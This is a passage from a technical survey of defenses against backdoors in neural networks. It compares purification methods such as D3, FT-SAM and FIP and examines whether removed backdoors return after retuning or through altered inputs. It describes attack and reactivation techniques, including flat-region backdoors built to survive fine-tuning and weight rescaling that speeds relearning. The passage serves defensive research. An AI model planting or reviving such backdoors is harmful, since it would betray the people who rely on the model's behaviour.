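The backdoored model gets a value of 1 and the clean model a value of 0. If the purified model scores 0.8 against the backdoored one in some layer, and the clean model scores 0.4, that layer contributes $(0.8-0.4)/(1-0.4)$, or about 0.67.

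Zhu, Liang and Wu found high coefficients in many purified models whose attack success rate was close to zero. In these models, the neurons that used to react to the trigger still respond to triggered images in much the same pattern, but the later layers no longer turn that response into the attacker's class. FST, for example, had a notably high coefficient. It resets the network's last layer, which cuts the connection between the old response and the output. SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had relatively low coefficients, which Zhu, Liang and Wu attribute to these methods' similarity to adversarial training.

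However, a high value doesn't prove that the backdoor survived. The purified model started from the backdoored model's weights, while the clean model presumably came from a separate training run, in which the neuron at a given position may have a completely different function. If so, that alone would make the purified model resemble the backdoored one more closely than the clean model does. Computing the same quantity for neurons that don't react to the trigger would show how much of the resemblance is due to the shared starting point.

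The coefficient also disagrees with the retuning test. Zhu and colleagues computed it for seven of their ten attacks, after passing it through a curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. On their scale a never-backdoored model scores about 0.12 and the original backdoored model about 0.88. ANP scored higher than BTI-DBF and SAU on all seven attacks, so by this measure it left the most behind. After retuning, it had the lowest attack success rate of the three:

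| Method | Average coefficient (rescaled) | Average attack success rate after retuning, same seven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.48 | 44% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 71% |
| SAU | 0.12 | 80% |

On average, SAU's models were about as different from the backdoored model as a clean network is, yet their backdoors returned most strongly. Zhu and colleagues present the coefficient as complementary evidence for their reactivation results, but the two measures conflict for these three methods. A network may be able to relearn a trigger quickly through neurons other than the ones it first used, which a comparison restricted to the original neurons would miss. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a low coefficient is a poor reason to trust a purified model.

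### Reactivation by altered inputs

An attacker often can't retune a model that someone else has deployed, but altering the triggered inputs can also reactivate some backdoors without changing the purified model's weights. Min and colleagues raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 by an average of 66 percentage points this way. Zhu, Liang and Wu report an average rise of 77 points for an attacker who can read the model's weights and 43 points for one who can only send it inputs and see its scores. In the 2026 re-test, altered inputs succeeded between 45% and 56% of the time against ANP, RNP, SAU and BTI-DBF, compared with 1.5% against idealised unlearning.

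Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can also mislead networks that never had a backdoor, so these figures alone don't show that a backdoor is dormant. As a control, Zhu, Liang and Wu tried their altered inputs on models that had never had one. When the attacker had access to the weights, these models assigned the inputs to the attacker's class 62% of the time, compared with 79% for purified models. Without access, the rates were 41% and 53%. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on a backdoor. The difference between the two kinds of model was largest on Tiny-ImageNet (40% against 71%, with access) and almost vanished for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without access (57% against 60%).

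Min and colleagues found that their altered inputs rarely worked on never-backdoored models, but they had chosen the inputs partly for that property, which makes the contrast with purified models less informative. It may not matter much to a defender whether an input would also work on a never-backdoored model, because an input classified as the attacker's class does harm either way. But the test of whether purification removed the backdoor is only how much more often the inputs work on the purified model than on a never-backdoored one.

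### A residue or an easily learned trigger

If the backdoor returns quickly during retuning, the reason is also ambiguous, because purification may have left part of the backdoor in the weights or the trigger may just be easy to learn.

The two-weight classifier from the previous section shows how the explanations differ. Its backdoor works when the trigger weight exceeds 2. A classifier that never had a backdoor has a trigger weight of about 0, so retuning must raise the weight by about 2 to create one. The weakly purified classifier, at 1.5, needs a rise of 0.5, and the strongly purified one, at −10, needs a rise of 12. All three have an attack success rate of zero. The weakly purified classifier has a residue, because it is closer to having a backdoor than one that never had a backdoor. The strongly purified classifier resists retuning best, but it isn't the cleanest, because it has learned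 to respond to the trigger in the opposite direction.

Exact purification may work partly in this second way, because it trains the model on triggered images with their correct labels. In Min and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, the exactly purified models averaged 2.2% after retuning and the never-backdoored model 2.7%. For the Blended attack, the figures were 4.9% and 8.1%. The differences are small, but exact purification can make a model harder to backdoor than one that never had a backdoor. The never-backdoored model is therefore the right standard for judging whether a backdoor is gone, while exact purification shows how much resistance a defender could hope to add.

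By that standard, the BadNet results are convincing. Training on five triggered images left the attack success rate at 0.2% in the never-backdoored model but raised it to 100% in the models from all five practical methods. The trigger was the same in every case, so an easily learned trigger can't explain the gap.

The Refool results are much harder to interpret. In Zhu and colleagues' re-test with two triggered images, the attack success rate of the model from idealised unlearning rose from 2.6% to 70.8%. They classify Refool as an attack whose backdoor is entangled with the features that the network uses for ordinary images, so training on the real trigger with correct labels might fail to separate the two and leave part of the backdoor in place. Refool's trigger, a reflection, might also be easy to learn from two examples. Neither explanation accounts for all the results. RNP's model reached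 only 27.0% on the same attack, and on Tiny-ImageNet idealised unlearning stayed at 0.1% on Refool but rose to 42.3% on Blended, whose backdoor had not come back on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues write that clean models are resilient to retuning, but their results tables do not include one, so a reader cannot use them to judge whether 70.8% is abnormally high for this trigger.

Four controls would help to separate a residue from ordinary learning:

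- Retune a never-backdoored model of the same design on exactly the same images. Its attack success rate shows how easy the trigger is to learn from scratch.
- Apply the purification method to a never-backdoored model before retuning it. Pruning neurons or resetting the last layer, as FST does, might make a network quicker to learn any new trigger, and the first control would miss this.
- Retune the purified model on a trigger that it has never met, but which a fresh model learns about as easily as the original. If the new trigger takes hold just as fast, there is no sign of a residue specific to the old one.
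- Vary the number of triggered images and compare how many each model needs to reach, say, a 50% attack success rate. A single number often leaves all the purified models at 100%, as with BadNet, and then can't rank them.

Min and colleagues used the first control. Yang and colleagues varied the number of examples but did not use that control. The second control is probably rare, since Abad and colleagues list behaviour under benign conditions among the things that papers on defences underreport. It needs only one clean model and one more run of a method that the researchers already have working.

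## What a model's position on the path says about reactivation

Min and colleagues attribute the results of the retuning test to how far purification moves a model along the backdoor-connected path. In their account, ordinary methods stop at weights where the trigger no longer works but which are still close to the backdoored model along the path, so a little retraining moves the model back. Exact purification moves the model further along the path, so the same retraining is not enough to return it.

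The explanation fits both sets of measurements, since the exactly purified models regain the backdoor latest on the way back along the path and also resist retuning best. But explaining relapse by a model's position on the path assumes that retuning moves models back roughly along that path and at similar speeds. If the speeds differed, a model that starts further away but moves faster could regain the backdoor just as soon.

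### Retraining the two-weight classifier

Both assumptions hold, more or less, for the two-weight classifier. Suppose an attacker retrains it on negative inputs that carry the trigger and the false label "positive", while clean examples keep $w_c$ at 2. With logistic loss and step size $\eta$, each step of gradient descent raises the trigger weight by

$$\frac{\eta}{1+e^{s}},$$

where $s$ is the current score of the triggered input. With $\eta = 0.1$, the trigger weight passes 2, where the backdoor starts to work, after 9 steps in the weakly purified classifier (a rise of 0.5), 29 steps in one that never had a backdoor (a rise of 2) and about 130 steps in the strongly purified one (a rise of 12).

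The path ranks the two purified classifiers in the same order, since the backdoor returned much sooner on the way back from the weak one. However, this classifier has only one weight that responds to the trigger, so retraining can only move it back along the line. Whether a deep network behaves the same way has to be tested.

### Straight paths and what a network relies on

The closest thing to a theory of these paths comes from work on spurious cues, features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. A network might recognise boats by the water around them and then fail on a boat in a garage. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues ask whether a simple low-loss path can connect networks that rely on different features.

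They define reliance through invariance. A network is invariant to a change in a single attribute of the input, such as the background, if making that change and leaving everything else alone does not raise the network's loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes. By this definition a backdoored network and a clean one are dissimilar, because adding the trigger raises the loss of only the backdoored one.

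Lubana and colleagues found curved paths of low loss between networks that relied on a cue and networks that ignored it, but no straight ones, even after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other. They conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order.

Experiments and a proof for a network with one hidden layer support the conjecture. The theorem is closer to the converse, that networks relying on features of different complexity cannot have a straight low-loss line between them. Such a line requires the same neurons to switch on for the same inputs in both networks, but detecting a more complex feature makes neurons switch on at a different rate.

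The conjecture lets a defender infer a change of mechanism from a barrier. But a defender who fine-tunes a model and finds no barrier would need the converse to conclude that the mechanism has survived, and the converse has exceptions. In one that Lubana and colleagues mention themselves, a straight line of solutions connects any two solutions of a system of linear equations, whatever features they use. Similarly, the two-weight classifier classifies every clean input correctly all the way from a trigger weight of 6 to one of −10, although its response to the trigger reverses.

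### Fine-tuning that leaves a cue in place

Lubana and colleagues added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the class. They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on these images, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the line back to the original network had no barrier on images with boxes, and the network still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network no longer relied on the box. When every image in the original training had a box, even a small learning rate produced a barrier. Such a network had learned nothing about the pictures themselves, so fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism.

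A large learning rate is not a practical remedy when clean data is scarce, because it damages accuracy. The researchers therefore designed connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_t\,\big|\,1 - \mathcal{L}_{\text{cue}}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\big| \;+\; \tfrac{1}{K}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on images without the cue. The second uses a network $\gamma(t)$ that blends the current weights with the original ones, where $t$ is drawn at random, usually near the middle of the line. This term is smallest when the blended network has a loss of 1 on images with the cue, so minimising it creates a barrier of limited height. The third term brings the network's average internal responses to images with and without the cue closer together, separately for each of the $K$ classes.

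The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with boxes in 70% of the images, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes. The last column shows how often the network's answer matches the box when the picture comes from a different class. A network that ignores the box should score about 10% in that column, and its scores in the other three should be about equal to each other.

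| Fine-tuning method | No box | Matching box | Random box | Picture replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| CBFT | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, the network's output still followed the box in most cases, even when the box contradicted the picture. CBFT removed nearly all of this reliance. The barrier term contributed only part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 but mattered much more on CIFAR-100, where leaving it out raised the score in the last column from 21.2% to 88.9%.

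Training for a barrier alone can also make a network answer against a cue instead of ignoring it. In another dataset, each CIFAR-10 picture came with a picture of a garment that indicated its class. Without the invariance term, CBFT produced a network that was right on 74.6% of pictures without the garment cue but only 28.2% of pictures with a matching one. The strongly purified classifier answers against its trigger in much the same way. Distance from the original mechanism is therefore a poor goal unless something else specifies which mechanism should replace it.

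### How far a trigger resembles a cue

The box is the same size as the BadNet patch. Both are easy patterns to learn, and fine-tuning on clean images may never train the model to ignore them. The cue experiments therefore make it plausible that a backdoor could survive mild fine-tuning, but they differ from backdoor attacks in three ways.

The box appears in most training images and agrees with their true labels, so a network can rely on it and learn less about the rest of the picture. A typical trigger appears in 5% of images or fewer, so the network still has to learn the ordinary task thoroughly. The trigger also indicates only one class, whereas the box has a position for each class. Finally, most attacks use false labels. A network that relies on the box and one that ignores it both do well on images with a matching box, so a barrier between them on that dataset has a clear meaning.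 A backdoored model and a purified one do not both do well on images with the trigger. Of the four attacks, LC is the most similar to a spurious cue because it keeps the true labels of its poisoned images.

CBFT also requires images that contain the cue. A defender against a backdoor would have to use a reconstructed trigger instead, and the barrier would not cover anything the reconstruction missed.

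### Distance without protection

A model can be far from the backdoored one in weight space without being any safer. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, reorder the neurons in a copy of a backdoored model to move it into a different basin. The copy can be far from the original, but it gives the same output for every input, so its backdoor works just as well.

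Rescaling layers also creates distance and can speed up relearning. Suppose the trigger weight of the two-weight classifier is a product $w_b = uv$, as if the trigger's signal passed through two layers. Let $u = v = \sqrt{6}$ in the backdoored model and $u = v = \sqrt{1.5}$ in the weakly purified one. Multiplying the purified model's $u$ by 10 and dividing its $v$ by 10 leaves every output unchanged but increases the distance between the two models from 1.7 to 10.1. Gradient descent initially raises $uv$ at a rate proportional to $u^2+v^2$, which goes from 3 to 150, so the rescaled model starts to relearn the backdoor fifty times as fast even though it is almost six times as far from the backdoored model.

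In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect in a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They compared a version trained on all the data with one trained after its developers had filtered out hazardous biology, and fine-tuned both on questions about that subject. The unfiltered model typically reached 60% accuracy on the training questions after 125 updates and the filtered one after 150. They then rescaled two sets of weights in the unfiltered model's attention layers so that the changes cancelled and its outputs stayed the same, and it needed 225 updates to reach the same accuracy. The speed of relearning therefore depends on how a model's weights represent a function as well as on the function itself.

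The error profile along the line is more informative than distance. In the $uv$ example, the backdoor returns at $t = 0.85$ on the line to the original purified model and at $t = 0.98$ on the line to the rescaled one. The profile correctly ranks the rescaled model as more fragile, while distance gives the opposite ranking.

But a profile can also mislead. Suppose the neurons of a purified model that relapses easily are reordered. Retraining it on the same images in the same order takes it through the same steps, with the neurons in their new places, so it relapses just as easily. But the line back to the backdoored model now averages unrelated neurons, and most networks on it would probably classify nothing well. Backdoor error would stay high almost all the way back, as it does for exact purification. Clean accuracy would collapse over the same stretch, which would reveal the problem. This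 is unlikely to have affected Min and colleagues' results, because their purified models started from the backdoored weights and clean error stayed almost flat.

### Evidence from unlearning

Unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, raises the same question. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues made ResNet-18 forget some unusual CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on those images fell to about 50%, then rose to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on only the remaining training images. A network trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50% under the same fine-tuning, so the recovery in accuracy came from something that unlearning had left in the network.

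Siddiqui and colleagues found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and whether a low-loss straight line joined them, predicted resistance to relearning. They then trained networks to move further from the original weights, in some cases with CBFT, and these networks resisted relearning better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the geometry themselves. It still does not isolate the effect of distance, since a method that pushes the weights away also changes which features the network uses.

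Distance is a worse predictor of relearning in language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 unlearned models from five methods. The rank correlation between distance and the amount relearned was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a more distant model always relearned less. The paper's own measure had a correlation of −0.78. This measure is high when the weights that changed most matter more for the forgotten material than for the material the model should keep. Without the models from the paper's own pruning method, the correlations were −0.10 for distance and −0.74 for the new measure. These figures exclude models that no longer worked properly. In a separate comparison, distance was greatest for models the researchers had ruined with random noise, so a large distance can also indicate damage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure separates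 pruning from ordinary fine-tuning far better than it ranks the fine-tuning methods among themselves.

The direction of the change seems to matter for backdoors too, but removing a suspicious direction doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will be slow to return. The backdoors that Yang and colleagues removed in this way returned more slowly than those removed by pruning. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that a backdoor returned quickly after a related method, which projects part of the weights out of a small add-on to a language model. One epoch of training on five poisoned examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 100%. The rate stayed at 0% for the model without the add-on and for a model whose add-on had been trained without a backdoor.

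Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, found that unlearned models in the same basin can differ substantially on measures of privacy, so sharing a basin does not make two models equivalent.

### Correlation, intervention and a decisive experiment

The original evidence for the deviation explanation compares one method that resists reactivation, exact purification, with five ordinary methods that do not. Exact purification differs from the others in its position on the path, but it is also the only one that trains on the real trigger. Training on the real trigger could produce both the favourable curve and the resistance, without one causing the other.

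Min and colleagues report "notable discrepancies" between the path results for BTI-DBF and exact purification, but later describe the two curves as similar. If the curves are similar, position on the path fails to predict BTI-DBF's relapse. However, Min and colleagues cite the lines between purified models when they describe this similarity, so it may not apply to the lines back to the backdoored model.

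Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) comes closer to an intervention, since taking a larger step towards the backdoored model during training changes the path and lowers the attack success rate after retuning. However, Zhu and colleagues found that PAM's models resisted retuning for BadNets, WaNet and IAD but not for Refool, SIG and Narcissus. Either PAM didn't move the models in the last three cases far enough along the path, or it did and the backdoor returned anyway. Only the second would count against the explanation, and determining which happened requires examining each model's path.

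A much more direct test could use existing models. The backdoor is inactive along most of the line to an exactly purified model. One could take the networks at, say, $t = 0.4$, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, confirm that their clean accuracy is about equal, and retune each on the same images. They all come from the same attack and purification run, so position is the main thing that varies. If the deviation explanation is right, the number of steps needed to reach a 50% attack success rate should rise steadily with $t$. For an ordinary method, one could extend the line beyond $t = 1$ for as long as clean accuracy stays high, and test whether the extra distance adds protection.

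*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind for unlearning, in which every method starts relearning from about 40% accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge. For backdoors, the comparison should also include a never-backdoored model and copies of the purified model moved the same distance in random directions. If the random copies resisted retuning equally well, the path would have no special role. It would also help to record how much of each model's movement during retuning points back towards the backdoored weights, because the explanation assumes that much of it does.

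## Fine-tuning that moves the model further away

The simplest way to remove a backdoor is to continue training the model on clean images, but this often fails. The model already classifies those images well, so the gradients are small and the weights hardly move. Zhu, Wei and colleagues demonstrated this in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), using a Blended backdoor in PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. They fine-tuned the model for 100 epochs on 5% of CIFAR-10's clean training images. The attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and the weights of most neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed almost the same size.

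A defender wants to keep the clean loss low while raising the backdoor loss, which is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. Like backdoor error, this loss is low while the backdoor works. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can compute only the clean loss, so fine-tuning can settle at weights where both losses are low.

### Continuing past the fine-tuned model

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2025) measured both losses along the line from a backdoored model $W_0$ to its fine-tuned version $W_1$, and continued in the same direction to $t=2$, where every weight has changed twice as much as in fine-tuning. They tested BadNets, WaNet, IAD and SSBA, and fine-tuned on all the clean images they had, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

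Between $t=0$ and $t=1$, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed flat for every attack except BadNets. Between $t=1$ and $t=2$, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate dropped, while the clean loss changed little. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the model in a useful direction, but not far enough.

Wei, Liu and Zha explain the late rise with a second-order approximation. If $W_0$ is a minimum of the backdoor loss, that loss has no slope there, and

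$$L_{\text{bd}}(W_t) - L_{\text{bd}}(W_0) \;\approx\; \frac{t^2}{2}\, d^\top H d, \qquad d = W_1 - W_0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss at $W_0$. The rise at $t=2$ is then four times the rise at $t=1$. They offer this only as a rough guide. The formula also allows for no rise at all, if the backdoor loss is flat in the direction $d$.

Both outcomes can occur in the two-weight classifier. Clean inputs have $z=0$, so the clean loss has no gradient for the trigger weight. If nothing else changes that weight, it stays at 6 for every $t$, and extending the line doesn't remove the backdoor. But many training rules include weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step. Suppose this lowers the trigger weight from 6 to 3.5 during fine-tuning. The backdoor still works at $t=1$, since the threshold is 2, but stops working at $t=1.6$. At $t=2$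 the weight is 1 and the attack success rate is zero, yet an attacker needs to raise the weight by only 1 to restore the backdoor, compared with 2 in a classifier that never had one. A low attack success rate beyond $t=1$ therefore doesn't show that the residue is gone.

Fine-tuning doesn't always get stuck this way. In the main comparison by Wei, Liu and Zha, which used only 5% of the training data, plain fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate to 1.7% for IAD and 17.1% for WaNet. Both are among the attacks whose backdoor loss stayed flat up to $t=1$ in the other experiment. The result evidently depends on how the fine-tuning is done, and more clean data doesn't guarantee a better one.

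### Making distance the objective

Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), the method that Wei, Liu and Zha propose, maximises the distance from the backdoored model subject to a limit on the clean loss:

$$\max_W\; d(W, W_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{clean}}(W) \le \epsilon.$$

Enforcing the limit exactly would be expensive, so in practice D3 replaces it with a penalty and minimises

$$-\,d(W_s, W_{0,s}) \;+\; \lambda \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{clean}}(W) - \epsilon\big).$$

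The subscript $s$ marks a selected part of the network. While the clean loss is below $\epsilon$, the penalty is zero and training only increases the distance. Once the clean loss exceeds $\epsilon$, training also reduces the loss through the penalty, whose strength is set by $\lambda$.

The default tolerance, $\epsilon = 0.1$, corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% for the correct class. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.5 lowered the average attack success rate over three attacks from 0.84% to 0.18% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.29% to 91.88%. The choice of $\lambda$ matters more. With $\lambda = 40$ instead of the default 10, the Blended backdoor still worked on 23.4% of triggered images.

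Pushing every weight away from its starting value would make the network overfit the small clean dataset. D3 therefore measures distance only on the linear layers. In PreAct-ResNet18, the only linear layer is the final one, which turns 512 features into ten class scores. The other layers still train on the clean loss. In the supplement to *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha also applied the method to ten layers, one at a time. It removed the backdoors each time, but clean accuracy was highest with the last three layers and lowest with the middle ones.

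A network could also gain distance by multiplying the final layer's weights by a large number, which changes the confidence of its answers but not the answers themselves. To prevent this, D3 rescales the selected weights after each step so that their overall size, $r$, stays at its original value. The distance then satisfies

$$\|W_s - W_{0,s}\|^2 = 2r^2 - 2\,\langle W_s, W_{0,s}\rangle,$$

so the weights can only move away by pointing in a different direction. This rules out the rescaling trick but not a reordering of the 512 features, although gradient descent is unlikely to find one by itself.

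The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent, averaged over seven attacks that each poisoned 10% of the training images. The defender had clean images amounting to 5% of the training set.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.04 | 96.91 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.09 | 38.86 |
| I-BAU | 87.50 | 19.52 |
| FT-SAM | 92.46 | 3.91 |
| SAU | 89.91 | 1.04 |
| D3 | 91.93 | 0.46 |

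D3 stayed effective when the attacker poisoned half the training images, and when the defender had only 1% of the clean data, though clean accuracy then fell by one to two points. It also worked against a hidden trigger in two text classifiers, lowering the attack success rate from 88.93% to 1.35% on one and from 96.68% to 1.23% on the other.

These measurements all describe the finished model. Wei, Liu and Zha did not test whether retuning it brings the backdoor back. They describe FST as a special case of D3, with $\epsilon = 0$ and the inner product $\langle W_s, W_{0,s}\rangle$ in place of distance. By the equation above, lowering the inner product at a fixed size is the same as increasing the distance. FST's backdoors returned strongly in Min and colleagues' retuning test. D3 also concentrates its changes on the final layer, so earlier layers might still respond to the trigger. Whether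 D3's backdoors return as easily is an open question.

### Sharp and flat minima

Other methods use the shape of the loss around the model instead of the model's distance from its starting point. At a minimum of the loss, each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature in one direction. Moving a distance $r$ in a direction with curvature $c$ raises the loss by about $cr^2/2$. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, is the total curvature. A minimum is sharp if these numbers are large and flat if they are small.

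Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, found that backdoored networks sit in sharper minima than clean ones, even when the loss is measured on clean data. They attribute this to the network having to fit clean and poisoned images at once. They then fine-tuned backdoored models on a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set. The table shows their results for BadNets on CIFAR-10.

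| Fine-tuning | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 6,625.8 | 100 | 92.96 |
| Last layer, ordinary gradient | 556.1 | 6,726.3 | 98.27 | 90.17 |
| Whole network, ordinary gradient | 4.42 | 25.36 | 4.87 | 85.92 |
| Last layer, natural gradient | 2.79 | 16.94 | 1.86 | 88.32 |

The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. Fine-tuning with it takes longer steps in directions that barely affect the predictions on clean images. Changes to weights that serve only the backdoor might well lie in such directions.

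The table doesn't show that flattening the minimum removed the backdoor. Curvature and attack success rate fall together, but the fine-tuning runs that lowered the curvature probably also moved the weights further, and Karim and colleagues did not separate the two effects. A comparison with Zhu and colleagues (2023) suggests that the amount of movement matters. Both groups fine-tuned a whole PreAct-ResNet18 with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs, using the same learning rate and about 1% of the clean data. Karim and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 4.77% and lost 6.5 points of clean accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues still had an attack success rate of 87.98% and lost 1.4 points. The model that lost its backdoor had evidently changed much more.

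Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, turned the idea into an explicit objective. Computing the Hessian at every step would cost too much, so they approximate its trace by the trace of the Fisher matrix $F$, which is the average squared length of the gradient for a single example. Their method, Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP), minimises

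$$L_{\text{clean}}(W) \;+\; \eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F) \;+\; \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(W_i - W_{0,i})^2.$$

The trace term pushes the model towards a flatter minimum. The last term protects clean accuracy by keeping weights near their original values, so FIP, unlike D3, penalises distance. The penalty is stronger for weights that the clean predictions depend on more, as measured by $\bar F_{ii}$ in the backdoored model. A faster version trains only the singular values of each weight matrix, which reduces the trainable parameters in one example layer from 819,200 to 256.

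Over 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, FIP lowered the attack success rate by an average of 95.86 points and clean accuracy by 2.28. On ImageNet, the drops were 95.44 and 2.40. FT-SAM lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 by almost as much, 94.29 points, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.53. In its developers' own tests, clean accuracy rose slightly on average, so the loss depends heavily on the settings.

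The theory behind FIP is weaker than its results. Karim and colleagues argue that the loss of a backdoored model has a larger Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how quickly the gradient can change. But the constant is only an upper limit on the curvature, so a larger one allows a sharper minimum without implying that training will reach one.

### What FT-SAM changes

FT-SAM fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training rule that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. Zhu and colleagues (2023) solve

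$$\min_W\; \max_{\|T_W^{-1} e\| \le \rho}\; L_{\text{clean}}(W + e),$$

where $e$ is a small change to the weights and $T_W$ is a diagonal matrix of their absolute values. Each training step has two parts:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights and move uphill to the point $W+e$, where the clean loss is higher. Because of $T_W$, large weights can move further than small ones.
2. Compute the gradient again at $W+e$ and use it to update the original weights $W$.

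The gradient at the shifted point is much larger than at $W$, so the model moves even though it already fits the clean images. (Path-Aware Minimization also takes its gradient at a shifted point, but shifts it back towards the backdoored model.)

Zhu and colleagues attribute FT-SAM's success to its effect on backdoor-related neurons, not to the flatness of the final minimum. In the last convolutional layer of their backdoored models, the neurons that reacted most to the trigger also tended to have the largest weights. FT-SAM perturbs these neurons most and shrinks their weights, while plain fine-tuning leaves them nearly unchanged.

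Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM left an average attack success rate of 2.47%, compared with 38.81% for plain fine-tuning. Across eight attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, the rates were 1.16% and 41.76%, though clean accuracy was about 3.6 points lower with FT-SAM. The strength of the trigger affects these figures. FT-SAM left the Blended attack with a success rate of 4.91% when the attack mixed in its pattern at a ratio of 0.1, but Wei, Liu and Zha got 11.61% at 0.2.

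In Min and colleagues' retuning test, the backdoor also returned in models fine-tuned with FT-SAM, so training for a flat minimum can suppress a backdoor without making it hard to restore.

### Backdoors in flat regions

A backdoor can lie in a flat region of the loss landscape. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, compared such backdoors with ordinary ones, using ResNet-18 and a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. They measured loss and accuracy along the straight line from each backdoored model to its fine-tuned version. For the ordinary backdoors, the loss on triggered images rose gradually and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero at the fine-tuned model. For the flat-region backdoors, that loss stayed low and the attack success rate stayed high along the whole line. Clean accuracy stayed about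 the same or improved slightly in both cases, so a defender without the trigger could not have used it to tell them apart.

In the second-order approximation, the rise in backdoor loss depends on the distance the model moves and on the curvature of the backdoor loss in that direction. If the curvature is 100 times lower, the model has to move ten times as far for the same rise. Short fine-tuning moves are then not enough to remove the backdoor, and a method that moves the model further should have an advantage.

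Wei, Liu and Zha found such an advantage when they tested several methods on backdoored models at three increasing levels of flatness. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for the Blended backdoor.

| Method | Least flat | Medium | Flattest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.8 | 83.4 | 82.2 |
| FT-SAM | 72.7 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| FST | 3.6 | 6.9 | 12.6 |
| D3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

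FT-SAM did no better than plain fine-tuning here, which makes sense if a search for flat minima tends to stay in a region that is already flat. FST and D3, which push the final layer away from its original weights, did far better, but they still got worse as the region became flatter. Wei, Liu and Zha did not test D3 on the backdoors that Pham and colleagues studied.

Curvature is therefore a poor test for backdoors. A suspicious model that is much sharper than a clean model of the same design, trained in the same way, deserves further investigation, but a flat model could still have a backdoor. The comparison is also unreliable between networks whose layers differ in scale. In the earlier example with a trigger weight $uv$, the rescaling that made relearning fifty times as fast would also multiply the largest curvature at a minimum of a squared-error loss by fifty, without changing the outputs.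 A fall in curvature during purification indicates that the model has changed but doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

### The choice of clean data

All these methods rely on clean images to keep the model useful while its weights move. In most experiments, those images come from the same source as the training data, but a real defender may not have such images. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of clean data, each equal in size to 5% of the training set. The table gives results in percent for plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM on a BadNets backdoor in CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and attack success rate second.

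| Clean data | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out CIFAR-10 images | 88.7 / 1.9 | 90.2 / 1.2 |
| The same kind of images with altered brightness | 88.2 / 1.6 | 89.7 / 1.6 |
| Synthetic images | 86.2 / 3.2 | 87.8 / 0.8 |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 76.4 / 1.7 | 79.7 / 0.8 |

Data from outside the original distribution mainly lowered clean accuracy. The attack success rate stayed low for this backdoor, although it became less predictable for some others. Pruning with ANP, which changes fewer weights, was less sensitive to such data and kept 82.7% accuracy with the ImageNet photographs.

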